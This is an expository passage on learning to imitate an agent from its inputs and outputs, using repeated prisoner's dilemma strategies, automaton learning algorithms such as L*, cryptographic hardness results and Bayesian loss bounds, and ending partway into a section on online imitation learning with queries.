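# Learning to imitate another agent from its inputs and outputs

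## What it means to imitate an agent

In the study of artificial agents, imitation means building a system that behaves as another agent would, using a record of that agent's inputs and actions. The agent may be a human driver, a chess program or a clerk answering letters. One early success in robotics was ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that learned in the late 1980s to drive a vehicle from camera images. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the field from ALVINN onward. Game theorists had studied a simpler version of the problem decades earlier. In "fictitious play", which dates from 1951, each player models the other by counting how often the other has made each move (Albrecht and Stone, 2018, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*).

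The idea also appears in AI safety. Yudkowsky's *Imitation-based agent* (2016) describes an AI whose central loop outputs whatever most closely matches what a reference human would do, and credits the proposal to Paul Christiano. The hope was that supervised learning makes such behaviour comparatively easy to specify, and that such a system might avoid some of the bad behaviour that comes with pursuing goals.

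Robotics papers usually call the observed agent the expert or the demonstrator. Albrecht and Stone's more neutral term, the modelled agent, fits better here because the problem doesn't require the agent to be good at anything.

### The agent as a policy

A *history* is the sequence of an agent's outputs and inputs up to a given moment. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each possible output after each possible history, written π(a | h) for output a after history h. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use these definitions and pair the policy with an environment ν, which gives a probability for each possible input once the history and the agent's latest output have fixed the situation. With x for inputs, the two together determine how likely any course of events is:

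P(a₁, x₁, a₂, x₂, …) = π(a₁) · ν(x₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁x₁) · ν(x₂ | a₁x₁a₂) · …

An agent's environment can include other agents. Meulemans and colleagues treat the other agents' policies as part of the agent's "personal environment", so from its perspective all inputs still come from one source. The ν factors do not include probabilities for the agent's own outputs, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states explicitly, so one can replace the agent's policy without changing the environment.

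Much of the theory treats an agent as nothing more than its policy. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the view that "there is no real distinction between an agent and a policy". This definition leaves out goals, beliefs and hardware, so two systems that work quite differently inside count as the same agent if they would respond alike after every possible history, including those that never occur. This standard is hard to meet with only a record of the histories that did occur.

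An agent that learns also fits the definition. Albrecht and Stone distinguish agents with fixed behaviour, such as one that responds only to its most recent observation, from agents that adapt to what they have seen. If the adaptation depends only on the history (and perhaps on chance), a single policy over whole histories still describes the agent before, during and after learning. The two kinds of agent differ in how much of the history an observer must take into account.

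### A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, a small game, illustrates these definitions. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who ran computer tournaments of the game in the 1980s, used these values, as reported in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015). A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Over many rounds, steady cooperation also earns each player more (3 a round) than taking turns exploiting each other (an average of 2.5).

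When the same two players meet repeatedly, a player's policy can depend on what its partner did before. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It won both of Axelrod's tournaments, according to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020). *Grim trigger* cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the first experiment with the game was in 1950, when two colleagues played it a hundred times. The mathematician John Nash described grim trigger in his comments on a draft report of that experiment.

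Suppose the partner cooperates, defects once, and then cooperates twice more (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Player's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | C | D | C | C | | |
| Tit for tat | C | C | D | C | 11 | 11 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | 13 | 8 |

The two policies give the same output in the first three rounds. They differ in the fourth, which is the first round where the partner has defected at some point but cooperated in the round just before.

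### Predicting the next output

The same model of an agent can serve three tasks, which use the product of π and ν above differently. A *predictor* estimates the π factors while the agent keeps acting. An *imitator* replaces the agent and supplies the π factors itself. A *steerer* leaves the agent in place and controls its inputs.

The usual score for a predictor is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If an output occurs, a predictor that gave it probability 0.8 has a loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and one that gave it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations* that a predictor with the right joint distribution over the whole sequence gets the lowest expected log loss by conditioning that distribution on the history so far.

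That lowest value is usually above zero, because some agents are partly random. Take an unsteady tit-for-tat player that, after its partner has cooperated, cooperates with probability 0.8 and slips into defection with probability 0.2. Even a predictor that knows these numbers exactly loses 0.500 a round on average. What one wants to know is how much more than this a worse predictor loses, and *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures that excess. For a true distribution p and a predicted distribution q,

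KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)],

with the sum running over the possible outputs. A second measure, *total variation distance*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event. For the unsteady player the measures come out as follows:

| Probability given to cooperation | Expected log loss | KL divergence | Total variation distance |
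|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.429 | 0.19 |

The two measures rank the wrong predictors differently. Log loss and KL divergence penalize overconfidence heavily. A predictor that assigned probability 1 to cooperation would incur infinite log loss the first time the player did not cooperate, although its total variation distance would be only 0.2.

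KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments, as Osa and colleagues stress. Swapping p and q in the middle row changes 0.193 to 0.223. The order matters when the learner cannot represent the agent exactly. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, but the learner can only represent a single-peaked distribution of steering angles. Minimising KL(agent‖learner) averages the two habits, which may steer the car straight into the obstacle, whereas minimising KL(learner‖agent) settles on one side. Fitting the learner to recorded data in the ordinary way minimises KL(agent‖learner), which is usually much easier to compute.

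### Acting in the agent's place

An imitator succeeds if replacing the agent with it leaves the probabilities of events unchanged. Matching π exactly after every history guarantees this in every environment. When the match is inexact, one can compare the distributions of histories that the agent and the imitator produce. Meulemans and colleagues define total variation distance over the next k steps for this purpose, and it never decreases as k increases. If the unsteady player's partner always cooperates, an imitator that cooperates half the time is at distance 0.30 from the player over one round and 0.39 over two. KL divergence doubles from 0.193 over one round to 0.385 over two.

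An imitator can guess an agent's actions well and still imitate it poorly. The best single guess about the unsteady player is always "cooperate", which is right 80% of the time. An imitator that acted on that guess would never defect, whereas the real player has an 89% chance of defecting at least once in ten rounds. To match the player's behaviour, the imitator has to defect at the same rate and after the same histories.

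How much of the behaviour must match is partly a matter of choice. Osa and colleagues state the general problem as minimising a difference between expert and learner over chosen features of behaviour, and a poor choice of features can make a bad imitator look perfect. For example, against a partner that flips a coin each round, tit for tat cooperates about half the time in the long run. A player that flips its own coin would match that rate while ignoring its partner's moves. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that some applications need the exact course of action while others need only a similar result.

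They also note that imitation does not generally aim to beat the expert. In the four rounds set out earlier, grim trigger earned 13 and tit for tat earned 11, but grim trigger still failed as an imitation of tit for tat.

### Choosing the agent's inputs

A steerer picks inputs to make the agent behave in a particular way. Its success is measured by the probability that the agent does what the steerer wanted, or by how often the agent does so over a long run. Sometimes the steerer also cares what it gives up to provide the inputs, and then success is measured by its own payoff. A steerer can use a model's predictions of the agent to plan its own moves, which Albrecht and Stone regard as arguably the most important use of a model of another agent.

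Steering an agent can require less knowledge of it than imitating it does. A steerer can get cooperation from a partner that follows either tit for tat or grim trigger by cooperating from the start, without finding out which of the two it faces. Against tit for tat, steady cooperation also earns the steerer the most in a game without a known end, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Albrecht and Stone mention an even coarser method, in which the model only sorts the other agent into a class and the system then plays a ready-made strategy that works against that class.

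A model used to steer an agent also has to be right about unusual histories, because whoever is steering may create them deliberately. A model used only for prediction can do well by being right about the histories that usually occur. For example, after the other player defects once, tit for tat will cooperate again once that player cooperates, but grim trigger never will.

### Where the data come from

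The easiest source to obtain is a *passive log*, a record of the agent responding to whatever inputs it happened to receive. The log contains the agent's outputs but not their probabilities. In an example from Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, the learner sees a driver turn right at a crossroads, but not that the driver would have done so 80% of the time. Estimating such a frequency requires seeing the same situation many times, and a long history hardly ever recurs in full. The learner must therefore assume that the agent treats some histories alike, for example by responding only to its partner's last move. Albrecht and Stone warn that if the learner neither knows nor can reconstruct the factors the agent responds to, its predictions can be very unreliable. Some policies also look identical in a given log, however long it is. For example, tit for tat and grim trigger both always cooperate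 with a partner that never defects.

An observer who can *choose the inputs* is better placed. The observer defects once, then cooperates twice and watches the second reply. In the table of moves above, that reply, in round 4, is enough to tell the strategies apart. But if the partner is playing grim trigger, the observer can earn at most 1 a round after the defection, instead of the 3 available before. *Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, which lists grim trigger as "mutually assured destruction", calls an early test defection dangerous for this reason.

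Some histories cannot come from either source. Suppose an imitator of tit for tat mistakenly defects in round 3 without provocation. Tit for tat never does this, so no record of its play contains the situation, whatever inputs the observer tried. *Correction* fills this gap. The imitator acts, and at each step the modelled agent gives the action it would have taken in the imitator's position. The best-known method of this type, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), adds these corrections to the training data, retrains the imitator and repeats. The data then cover the histories that the imitator actually reaches, including those containing its mistakes. But the method needs the agent's continuing help. In robotics, where each trial occupies a machine and often a person, Osa and colleagues list the resources needed to gather examples among the features that distinguish imitation from ordinary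 supervised learning.

### Four views of what imitation requires

On the simplest view, an imitator needs only a good predictor. It draws an output from the predictor's distribution, adds it to the history, and repeats. Ortega and colleagues object that an imitator must treat its own outputs as *interventions*, actions it has set itself and which are therefore no evidence about hidden facts that would have guided the modelled agent. Others argue that predicting an agent is different from being one, so a system trained to predict may end up working quite differently from the agent it predicts. Proponents of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the goals behind observed behaviour, would have the learner infer what the agent is trying to achieve and pursue that instead of copying what the agent did.

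## What an agent's inputs and outputs can reveal about it

These four views disagree about how to use a record of an agent's behaviour, but the same limits on what it can reveal apply to all of them. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the simplest limit. Tit for tat, grim trigger and the *unconditional cooperator*, which cooperates whatever its partner does, all cooperate in every round if their partner does. Each of the three policies gives such a record probability 1, however long it is, so an observer who began by thinking them equally likely should still think so after a million rounds.

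That observer can predict the player perfectly as long as the partner keeps cooperating, but the model may fail in other conditions. For example, a steerer seeking its own payoff would earn 5 a round by always defecting against the unconditional cooperator, but against either of the other two it would earn 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that.

### The shortest test

To tell the three players apart, an observer has to defect at some point. If it defects in round 1, only the unconditional cooperator still cooperates in round 2. To tell the other two apart, the observer cooperates in round 2 and looks at what the player does in round 3.

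| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Observer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's move | D | C | C | |
| Unconditional cooperator | C | C | C | 11 |
| Tit for tat | C | D | C | 8 |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | 5 |

No shorter test can tell the three players apart, because a single reply sorts them into at most two groups. No other test of the same length works either. If the observer defects twice, tit for tat and grim trigger both defect in rounds 2 and 3. If the observer begins by cooperating, only one informative reply is left.

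Three rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned the observer 9 points. Compared with that, the observer gains 2 points by testing an unconditional cooperator and loses 1 by testing tit for tat. If the other agent plays grim trigger, the observer loses 4 points over the three rounds and continues to lose points afterward.

### Tests that rule out other tests

An observer can test grim trigger only once, because every later experiment has the same result. The observer can't go back and find out how the player would have responded to a defection in round 5.

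A single match may not be enough to identify an agent, even when some test can separate any two of the candidates. Grim trigger cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects forever. Suppose one variant punishes a defection in round 1 forever but overlooks all later ones, and another overlooks a defection in round 1 and plays grim trigger from then on. An observer who defects in round 1 can't tell grim trigger from the first variant, since both will now defect forever. An observer who cooperates in round 1 can't tell it from the second, since the two play identically from then on. So no single match separates all three. Edward Moore proved in his 1956 paper on sequential machines that a machine can have states that are all distinguishable in pairs, even though no single run is guaranteed to reveal which state it started in.

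Returning the agent to its starting condition, called a *reset*, solves the problem. Two matches are then enough to tell the three players apart, one match with a defection in round 1 and another with a defection in round 2. A program that one can copy and restart is easy to reset, but a person is hard to reset because they will remember the first match.

### Learning a finite automaton

All the players so far are *finite automata*. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, an output for each state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input. Tit for tat has two states, one for each possible last move by its partner, and starts in the cooperative one.

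Moore also showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine if its size is unknown. An observer who has seen grim trigger defect while its opponent cooperated for ten rounds can't rule out a player that forgives after eleven. E. Mark Gold later found two ways to deal with this problem, which Schapire (1988) summarises in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*. A learner can identify the machine "in the limit", meaning its guesses eventually become right and stay right, though it may never know that this has happened. Alternatively, a learner that has a reset and knows the number of states beforehand can identify the machine in finite time.

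Both results assume that the learner chooses the inputs. A learner who only has a log can easily find an automaton that fits it by giving every recorded history its own state, but that automaton gives no basis for predicting what happens after any other history. A natural remedy is to look for the smallest automaton that fits, which forces the learner to treat some histories alike. Gold and Dana Angluin each proved that finding an automaton of at most n states that agrees with a given sample is *NP-complete*. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem without the running time exploding as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Albrecht and Stone report that learning another agent's automaton remains NP-complete even if an approximate answer will do. These are worst-case results, and a particular log may be much easier.

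### L\* on tit for tat

A learner who can ask questions avoids this difficulty. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) allows two kinds. In a *membership query*, the learner resets the agent, feeds it a chosen sequence of inputs and notes the reply. In an *equivalence query*, the learner gives a complete conjecture about the agent to a teacher, who either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a sequence of inputs after which the agent and the conjecture differ. Angluin's algorithm, L\*, uses these queries to find the exact automaton, and the number it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states.

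L\* keeps its results in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a history of inputs, and each column for a *test*, a sequence of inputs that follows the history. Each entry is the agent's output after both. The upper rows are histories that may represent states, and the lower rows extend each of them by one input. The learner can read an automaton off the table once the table is closed and consistent. *Limitations of Learning in Automata-Based Systems* (Oliveira, 2010) sets out these two conditions for modelling opponents. The table is *closed* if every lower row matches some upper row, so that every input leads to a state already in the model. It is *consistent* if any two upper rows that match still match after the learner adds the same input to both histories.

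With tit for tat, L\* starts from the empty history and the empty test, which just looks at the agent's next move. It makes three queries. The player cooperates at the start, cooperates after C and defects after D. The row for D matches nothing in the upper part, so the table isn't closed. L\* moves D to the upper part and queries its two extensions, DC and DD:

| Partner's moves so far | Part of the table | Player's next move |
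|---|---|---|
| (none) | upper | C |
| D | upper | D |
| C | lower | C |
| DC | lower | C |
| DD | lower | D |

The table is now closed, and it is consistent because the two upper rows differ. It describes a machine with two states, where input C always leads to the cooperating state and input D always leads to the defecting state. This machine is tit for tat, and the teacher confirms it after five membership queries and one equivalence query. For grim trigger, the only entry that changes is the one for DC, after which the player defects, so the machine can't leave the defecting state.

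*Tit for two tats*, which defects only after two defections in a row, shows why L\* needs the teacher. The strategy cooperates at the start, after C and after D, so the first table is already closed and consistent, and L\* conjectures an unconditional cooperator. The teacher replies with the counterexample DD. L\* adds D and DD to the upper part of the table, which makes the table inconsistent. The rows for the empty history and for D match, but after one more defection the player cooperates in the first case and defects in the second. L\* resolves this by adding "one more D" as a second test.

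| Partner's moves so far | Part of the table | Next move | Next move after one more D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | upper | C | C |
| D | upper | C | D |
| DD | upper | D | D |
| C | lower | C | C |
| DC | lower | C | C |
| DDC | lower | C | C |
| DDD | lower | D | D |

The table now has three different rows, one for each state of the correct machine. The table grows quickly with the number of states. In a worked example in the lecture slides *Learning with queries*, a four-state machine needs a table of thirteen histories and three tests.

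### Doing without the teacher

Real agents rarely come with a teacher who knows their policy. Carmel and Markovitch adapted L\* to games without a teacher, and Oliveira later studied a learner that gets correct answers to its questions but has no one to correct its conjectures. In one example, the true machine has five states. The learner starts with a one-state model and revises it to three states after seeing an output that contradicts it. The three-state model is still wrong, even though its table is closed and consistent. Oliveira proves that the learner will find the right machine if it looks enough steps ahead, but it needs some idea of the machine's size to know how many steps are enough.

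Even a simple agent can take many matches to learn without a teacher. For example, an automaton with only 22 states can represent a player that cooperates unless its partner opens with one particular sequence of twenty moves, after which it defects forever. But there are 1,048,576 possible openings, and each match tests only one, so a learner without a teacher may have to play about a million matches to find the sequence. A teacher could reveal it with a single counterexample.

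Random testing is an easier substitute, and Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987) compares equivalence queries with learning from random samples. The learner draws histories at random and checks its conjecture on each. If the conjecture is wrong on more than a fraction ε of such histories, the chance that it passes m independent checks is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. For ε = 1%, that chance falls below 1% after 459 checks. The guarantee applies only to histories drawn in the same way. If the learner draws openings by tossing coins, the conjecture "always cooperates" will almost certainly pass 459 checks against the player with the twenty-move trigger. The conjecture is within the 1% limit because it fails on only about one opening in a million, but it would not help a steerer find that opening.

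*Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* describes when random exploration can replace the teacher. The *cover time* of a machine is roughly how long a random walk takes to visit all its states. If the learner's initial random walk visits every state, the procedure produces a model equivalent to the true machine. Tit for tat has a cover time of a few rounds. The player with the twenty-move trigger also has few states, but they include one that a random walk hardly ever reaches.

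### Doing without the reset

L\* also relies on a reset before each query. *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) gave the first provably effective algorithms that don't need one. A *homing sequence* is a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended in, so the learner doesn't have to return it to the start. For tit for tat, a single cooperation is enough, because it always leaves the player in its cooperative state. Rivest and Schapire's algorithm still needs a teacher's counterexamples. It outputs a correct model with probability as close to 1 as desired, in time polynomial in the machine's size and the length of the longest counterexample.

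Knowing an agent's current state doesn't help an experimenter return it to an earlier one, though. Schapire notes that without a reset, the experimenter will sooner or later enter a set of states with no exit, and can then learn only about those. With grim trigger, that set is the single defecting state. "It always defects" is then a correct and complete model of the player for the rest of the match, but it would imitate grim trigger very poorly in a new match.

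By contrast, Rivest and Schapire's algorithms for *permutation automata*, machines in which every input is reversible, need neither a reset nor a teacher. Schapire's earlier procedure worked out the structure of a machine based on Rubik's Cube, with about 10¹⁹ states, in about two minutes on a 1980s computer, and visited only about one state in 10¹⁴. It could do this because it counted *tests* instead of listing states. A test here is a series of inputs followed by one observation, and two tests are treated as the same if they give the same result from every state. Schapire calls the number of different tests the machine's *diversity*, which may be as small as the logarithm of the number of states. An agent with a huge number of states is therefore not necessarily hard to learn if the states have some regular structure.

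### How much a model must remember

For agents that act partly by chance, L\*'s comparison of rows becomes a comparison of probabilities. A model may treat two histories h and h′ as the same state only if the agent would respond alike to every future series of inputs after both:

P(a₁…aₖ | x₁…xₖ, h) = P(a₁…aₖ | x₁…xₖ, h′)

for every length k, every series of inputs x₁…xₖ and every series of outputs a₁…aₖ. A class of histories that are alike in this sense is a *causal state*, and the machine built from these classes is an *ε-transducer*. It keeps everything in the past that bears on the agent's future responses and discards the rest.

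Two histories can lead to the same next output and still belong to different causal states. Tit for two tats cooperates both at the start and after one defection, but another defection makes it defect only in the second case. Chance by itself requires no extra memory. The unsteady tit-for-tat player from earlier has two causal states if it always defects after a defection, just like the steady version. Some simple policies have infinitely many causal states. A player that answers its partner's nth defection with n rounds of punishment has to count the defections, and no finite automaton can do that for matches of unlimited length.

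Many practical models use a fixed window, such as the last ten rounds. If the window contains only the partner's moves, no length is enough to predict grim trigger's play. In a ten-round window, one defection followed by ten cooperations looks the same as ten cooperations alone, but grim trigger defects in the first case and cooperates in the second. One round is enough if the window also includes the player's own moves. The rule "cooperate in round 1, and later only if both players cooperated in the last round" reproduces grim trigger's play exactly, because its own defection in the last round shows that the partner defected at some point before that.

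That rule and "defect if the partner has ever defected" agree on every history that grim trigger can produce. They differ only after the player has made a move that grim trigger never makes, such as defecting without provocation or cooperating after its partner has defected. No choice of inputs will therefore reveal which rule the player follows, though an imitator that makes a mistake may need to know. If the agent also responds to inputs that the observer can't see, the recorded history may not determine its state.

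### Behaviour that is too hard to learn

A learner can also fail because it lacks computing time, even when it has all the information it needs. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) derives this from public-key encryption. Alice publishes a function f that anyone can compute but only she can feasibly invert, using a secret she kept when she created it. Bob encrypts a message x as f(x) and sends it to her. Eve, who intercepts f(x), wants to learn how Alice decrypts.

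Eve can generate as many examples of Alice's behaviour as she needs. She picks any x and computes y = f(x), and the pair (y, x) shows exactly what Alice would output on receiving y. If Eve could learn Alice's behaviour from such pairs in feasible time, she could read Bob's messages. So if the encryption is secure, Alice's behaviour is not learnable in feasible time.

In a toy version of RSA, a widely used encryption system, Alice publishes the numbers 33 and 3. A message x is encrypted as f(x), the remainder when x³ is divided by 33, so 2 becomes 8. Alice decrypts by raising what she receives to the 7th power and again taking the remainder, which turns 8 back into 2. She calculated the 7 from 3 and 11, the factors of 33. Anyone can factor 33, but nobody has published a feasible way for an ordinary computer to factor a well-chosen number of several hundred digits. Even with a number that large,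 what Eve has fully determines Alice's policy, and a short program can carry it out.

Kearns and Valiant contrast this with the *one-time pad*, in which Alice and Bob share a long table of random bits and use each bit once. Eve learns nothing from the encrypted messages, however powerful her computer, and no small program underlies the exchange. Unlike the one-time pad, the public-key problem has a simple rule to find, so Kearns and Valiant regard it as "fair".

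Kearns and Valiant's theorems cover modest classes of behaviour: logical formulas, finite automata and simplified neural networks of fixed depth. An algorithm that could learn any of these classes in polynomial time from random examples could also break RSA. This holds even if the algorithm predicts only slightly better than guessing, and whatever form its model takes. The freedom in the model's form makes the result stronger than Gold and Angluin's NP-completeness result, which concerns the search for a small automaton. A learner might escape that result by using another kind of model, and Kearns and Valiant mention a class of logical formulas for which this works. The cryptographic results rule out this escape for the classes they cover, assuming the codes are secure.

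L\* learns finite automata efficiently, so choosing inputs (with a teacher's help) can save computation as well as provide information. But it doesn't always help enough to make learning feasible. Cryptographers have built *pseudorandom functions*, which have short programs, yet no feasible learner can distinguish them from random functions, even if it chooses every input.

How much these theorems matter depends on the agent. A tit-for-tat player's strategy is easy to learn from its inputs and outputs. The theorems imply only that some members of a class are hard to learn, so most agents of practical interest could still be easy. But even an ordinary agent, such as a clerk who uses decryption software at work, can have some outputs that can't be learned this way, and imitating the clerk would require the decryption key as well as the log of inputs and outputs.

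### When the true policy is missing or improbable

Every learner considers some range of policies, its *hypothesis class*. A problem is *realizable* if the true policy is in the class. For an example that isn't realizable, suppose the learner's only hypotheses are biased coins, which cooperate with some fixed probability whatever the partner does, and the agent is tit for tat. Against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time at random, the learner settles on a coin that cooperates 90% of the time, with a log loss of 0.325 a round. More data of the same kind won't reduce that, although the right model would have a loss of zero. If the partner then switches to cooperating 10% of the time, the loss rises to 2.08 a round until the learner adjusts, because the fitted coin describes the partner's habits as much as the agent's.

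The realizable case comes with a guarantee. Let the learner give each policy a prior weight and predict with the weighted average, updating the weights by Bayes' rule. If the true policy has prior weight w, the average gives any sequence of outputs at least w times the probability that the true policy gives it. Taking logarithms,

learner's total log loss ≤ true policy's total log loss + ln(1/w).

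The excess loss stays below a fixed limit however long the run. Suppose the learner gives the unconditional cooperator a weight of 0.98 and tit for tat and grim trigger 0.01 each, and the player is in fact tit for tat. While the partner cooperates, the learner loses nothing and the weights don't change. When the partner first defects, the player defects in reply. The learner gave that reply a probability of 0.02, so it loses 3.91. Tit for tat and grim trigger are now equally likely, so when the partner cooperates again, the player's reply adds 0.69 to the loss. The total is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.61, where 0.01 is the weight tit for tat started with.

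The ceiling is only useful if w isn't too small. A learner that favours simple hypotheses might assign a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ to a policy that takes K bits to describe, which makes the ceiling about 0.69K, or about 7 for ten bits. For a policy as complicated as a human brain, K could be enormous, and the learner could make a great many mistakes before the guarantee helped. This situation is informally called *pseudorealizability*. The true policy is among the hypotheses, but has so little weight that for practical amounts of data it might as well be absent.

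Simpler policies dominate the predictions until the data outweigh their initial advantage over the true policy. The more closely a simpler policy matches the true one, the longer this takes. Suppose the agent is the unsteady player, its partner always cooperates, and the simpler policy is a fair coin. The data favour the true policy by an average of 0.193 nats a round (the KL divergence between the two), so it takes about 3.6 rounds to offset each bit of the coin's initial advantage. Against a policy that cooperates 79% of the time, compared with the agent's 80%, it takes about 2,300 rounds per bit. Such a close match does little harm as long as the inputs stay the same. A policy that matches the agent on every history in the log but differs elsewhere is more worrying, because more data of the same kind will never reduce its advantage.

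A learner can also frame its hypotheses in terms of the agent's goals, although different goals can lead to the same policy. Whatever the form, identifying a policy from outside takes four things, and they differ in how easily a learner would notice that one is missing:

- Varied inputs, which produce histories on which the candidate policies differ. If the agent can enter states that it can't leave, the observer also needs a reset or several copies of the agent. Nothing in the log gives a shortage away, since the wrong model may predict all of it perfectly.
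- Enough memory in the model to keep apart any histories after which the agent would respond differently. A model with too little memory lumps them together, and a perfectly regular agent then looks erratic.
- A suitable hypothesis class, with the true policy in it and enough prior weight on that policy for the available data to find it. One warning sign of a bad class is a fitted model that changes whenever the agent's partner does.
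- Enough computation to find the policy that the data determine. A learner that runs out may see only coin tosses where a short program is producing every reply.

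## The view that imitation is prediction followed by sampling

With enough data of the right kind, a learner can predict an agent's outputs well. On the simplest view of imitation, the learner then only has to sample from its predictions, one output at a time. Language models write text this way. One name for a predictor combined with a sampler is a *mimic*.

The case for this view starts from an identity. A mimic that samples from a predictor ρ produces each possible history with exactly the probability that ρ gives it. If the agent and the mimic face the same environment, the environment's probabilities cancel, and

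KL(agent's histories ‖ mimic's histories) = expected total log loss of ρ − expected total log loss of a perfect predictor,

where both expectations are over the agent's own play. The left side measures how well the mimic imitates and the right side how well ρ predicts, so in this sense any improvement in prediction is an equal improvement in imitation.

Anyone who knows the agent can also forecast what a good mimic will do. A manager who knows that a clerk turns down 30% of refund requests can expect about the same from a mimic of the clerk, without understanding how the mimic works. The forecast still holds if the manager filters the outputs. If she draws letters from the mimic until one is polite, she gets the same mix of letters as the clerk's own polite ones. But the forecast can fail if someone trains the mimic further to get results. Suppose that of every 100 letters the clerk writes,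 18 explain the decision carefully and satisfy the customer half the time, one gives a full refund and always satisfies the customer, and the other 81 never satisfy the customer. Nine in ten of the clerk's successful letters are explanations, but a mimic trained hard enough on customer satisfaction will send only refunds.

### Defining a person by a record

If prediction is enough for imitation, a record of someone's behaviour could serve as a definition of that person. Paul Christiano's work on indirect normativity shows why one might want such a definition. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences,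 though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), the proposal takes a mathematical model of one human brain, gives it an environment in which to reflect for centuries, and adopts the utility function (a numerical scale of how good outcomes are) that it arrives at.

One could model the person from a long log of their inputs and outputs by taking every program that could have produced the log, giving shorter programs more weight, and defining the person as the resulting mixture. This would not require understanding the brain or running the mixture, because a definition can be exact even if it is impractical to compute. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the proposed utility function to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but hard to calculate exactly.

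Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already identified a problem with definitions that rely on simplicity. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may be essentially a description of the universe, which doesn't isolate the person. Such a program could fit the log perfectly, but it's much less clear what it would output for inputs that its universe never supplies, such as centuries of undisturbed reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that choosing what to model is already an ethical decision. Its writer is less charitable when hungry, for example, and would have to decide whether the model should get hungry too. A log raises the same issue because it records the person's behaviour in whatever state they were in.

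### The Bayesian guarantee

The earlier limit on a Bayesian learner's log loss also limits how far its predictions can be from the agent's policy. Let π be the true policy, w its prior weight, and ξ the mixture, meaning the weighted average of all the candidates. For any series of outputs, the mixture's excess loss is

ln[π(a₁…aₙ) / ξ(a₁…aₙ)] ≤ ln(1/w).

Both probabilities are products over rounds, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per round. The expected value of each term, given the history hₜ so far, is the KL divergence between the true policy and the mixture in that round. Adding these up gives

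Σₜ E[KL(π(· | hₜ) ‖ ξ(· | hₜ))] ≤ ln(1/w).

If the true policy has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total is at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), however long the log is. Treating the unsteady tit-for-tat player as a fair coin adds 0.193 nats to the total each round, so the mixture can be that wrong for at most about 360 rounds on average. The bound holds in any environment because the learner takes the inputs as given and doesn't need to predict them.

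### When the mimic writes the history

This guarantee holds in expectation over histories that the modelled agent produces. It is much less reassuring once the mimic takes over and produces the histories itself.

One problem is that the learner may incur only a small part of the allowed 69 nats of loss during the log. The earlier learner that gave a weight of 0.98 to the unconditional cooperator and 0.01 each to tit for tat and grim trigger still has those weights after a million rounds with a cooperative partner. Suppose the agent is tit for tat, the mimic takes over, and the partner then defects for the first time. In the next round the mimic cooperates with probability 0.98, whereas tit for tat would certainly defect. The guarantee allows this because it limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs.

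Small errors can also lead the mimic into situations that the agent never reaches. Suppose a mimic of tit for tat defects without provocation with probability 0.001 in each round. As a predictor it loses only 0.001 nats a round, but over 1,000 rounds the mimic has a 63% chance of at least one such defection. Tit for tat never produces the resulting history, so the guarantee doesn't cover what the mimic does next. (Finite-sample results on training with log loss bear on how fast such errors build up.)

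### Asking when the candidates disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) repairs the guarantee by letting the imitator ask for help. In each round, the imitator either acts or has the modelled agent pick the action. There is no separate training phase, and the environment never restarts. Earlier theory assumed environments that do restart, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues also want to cover cases such as a sales representative emailing potential clients, where a damaged relationship can't be reset.

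The imitator keeps a weight for each candidate policy and updates the weights by Bayes' rule only on rounds in which the agent acted. It doesn't treat its own actions as evidence, a restriction that Ortega and colleagues defend for other reasons.

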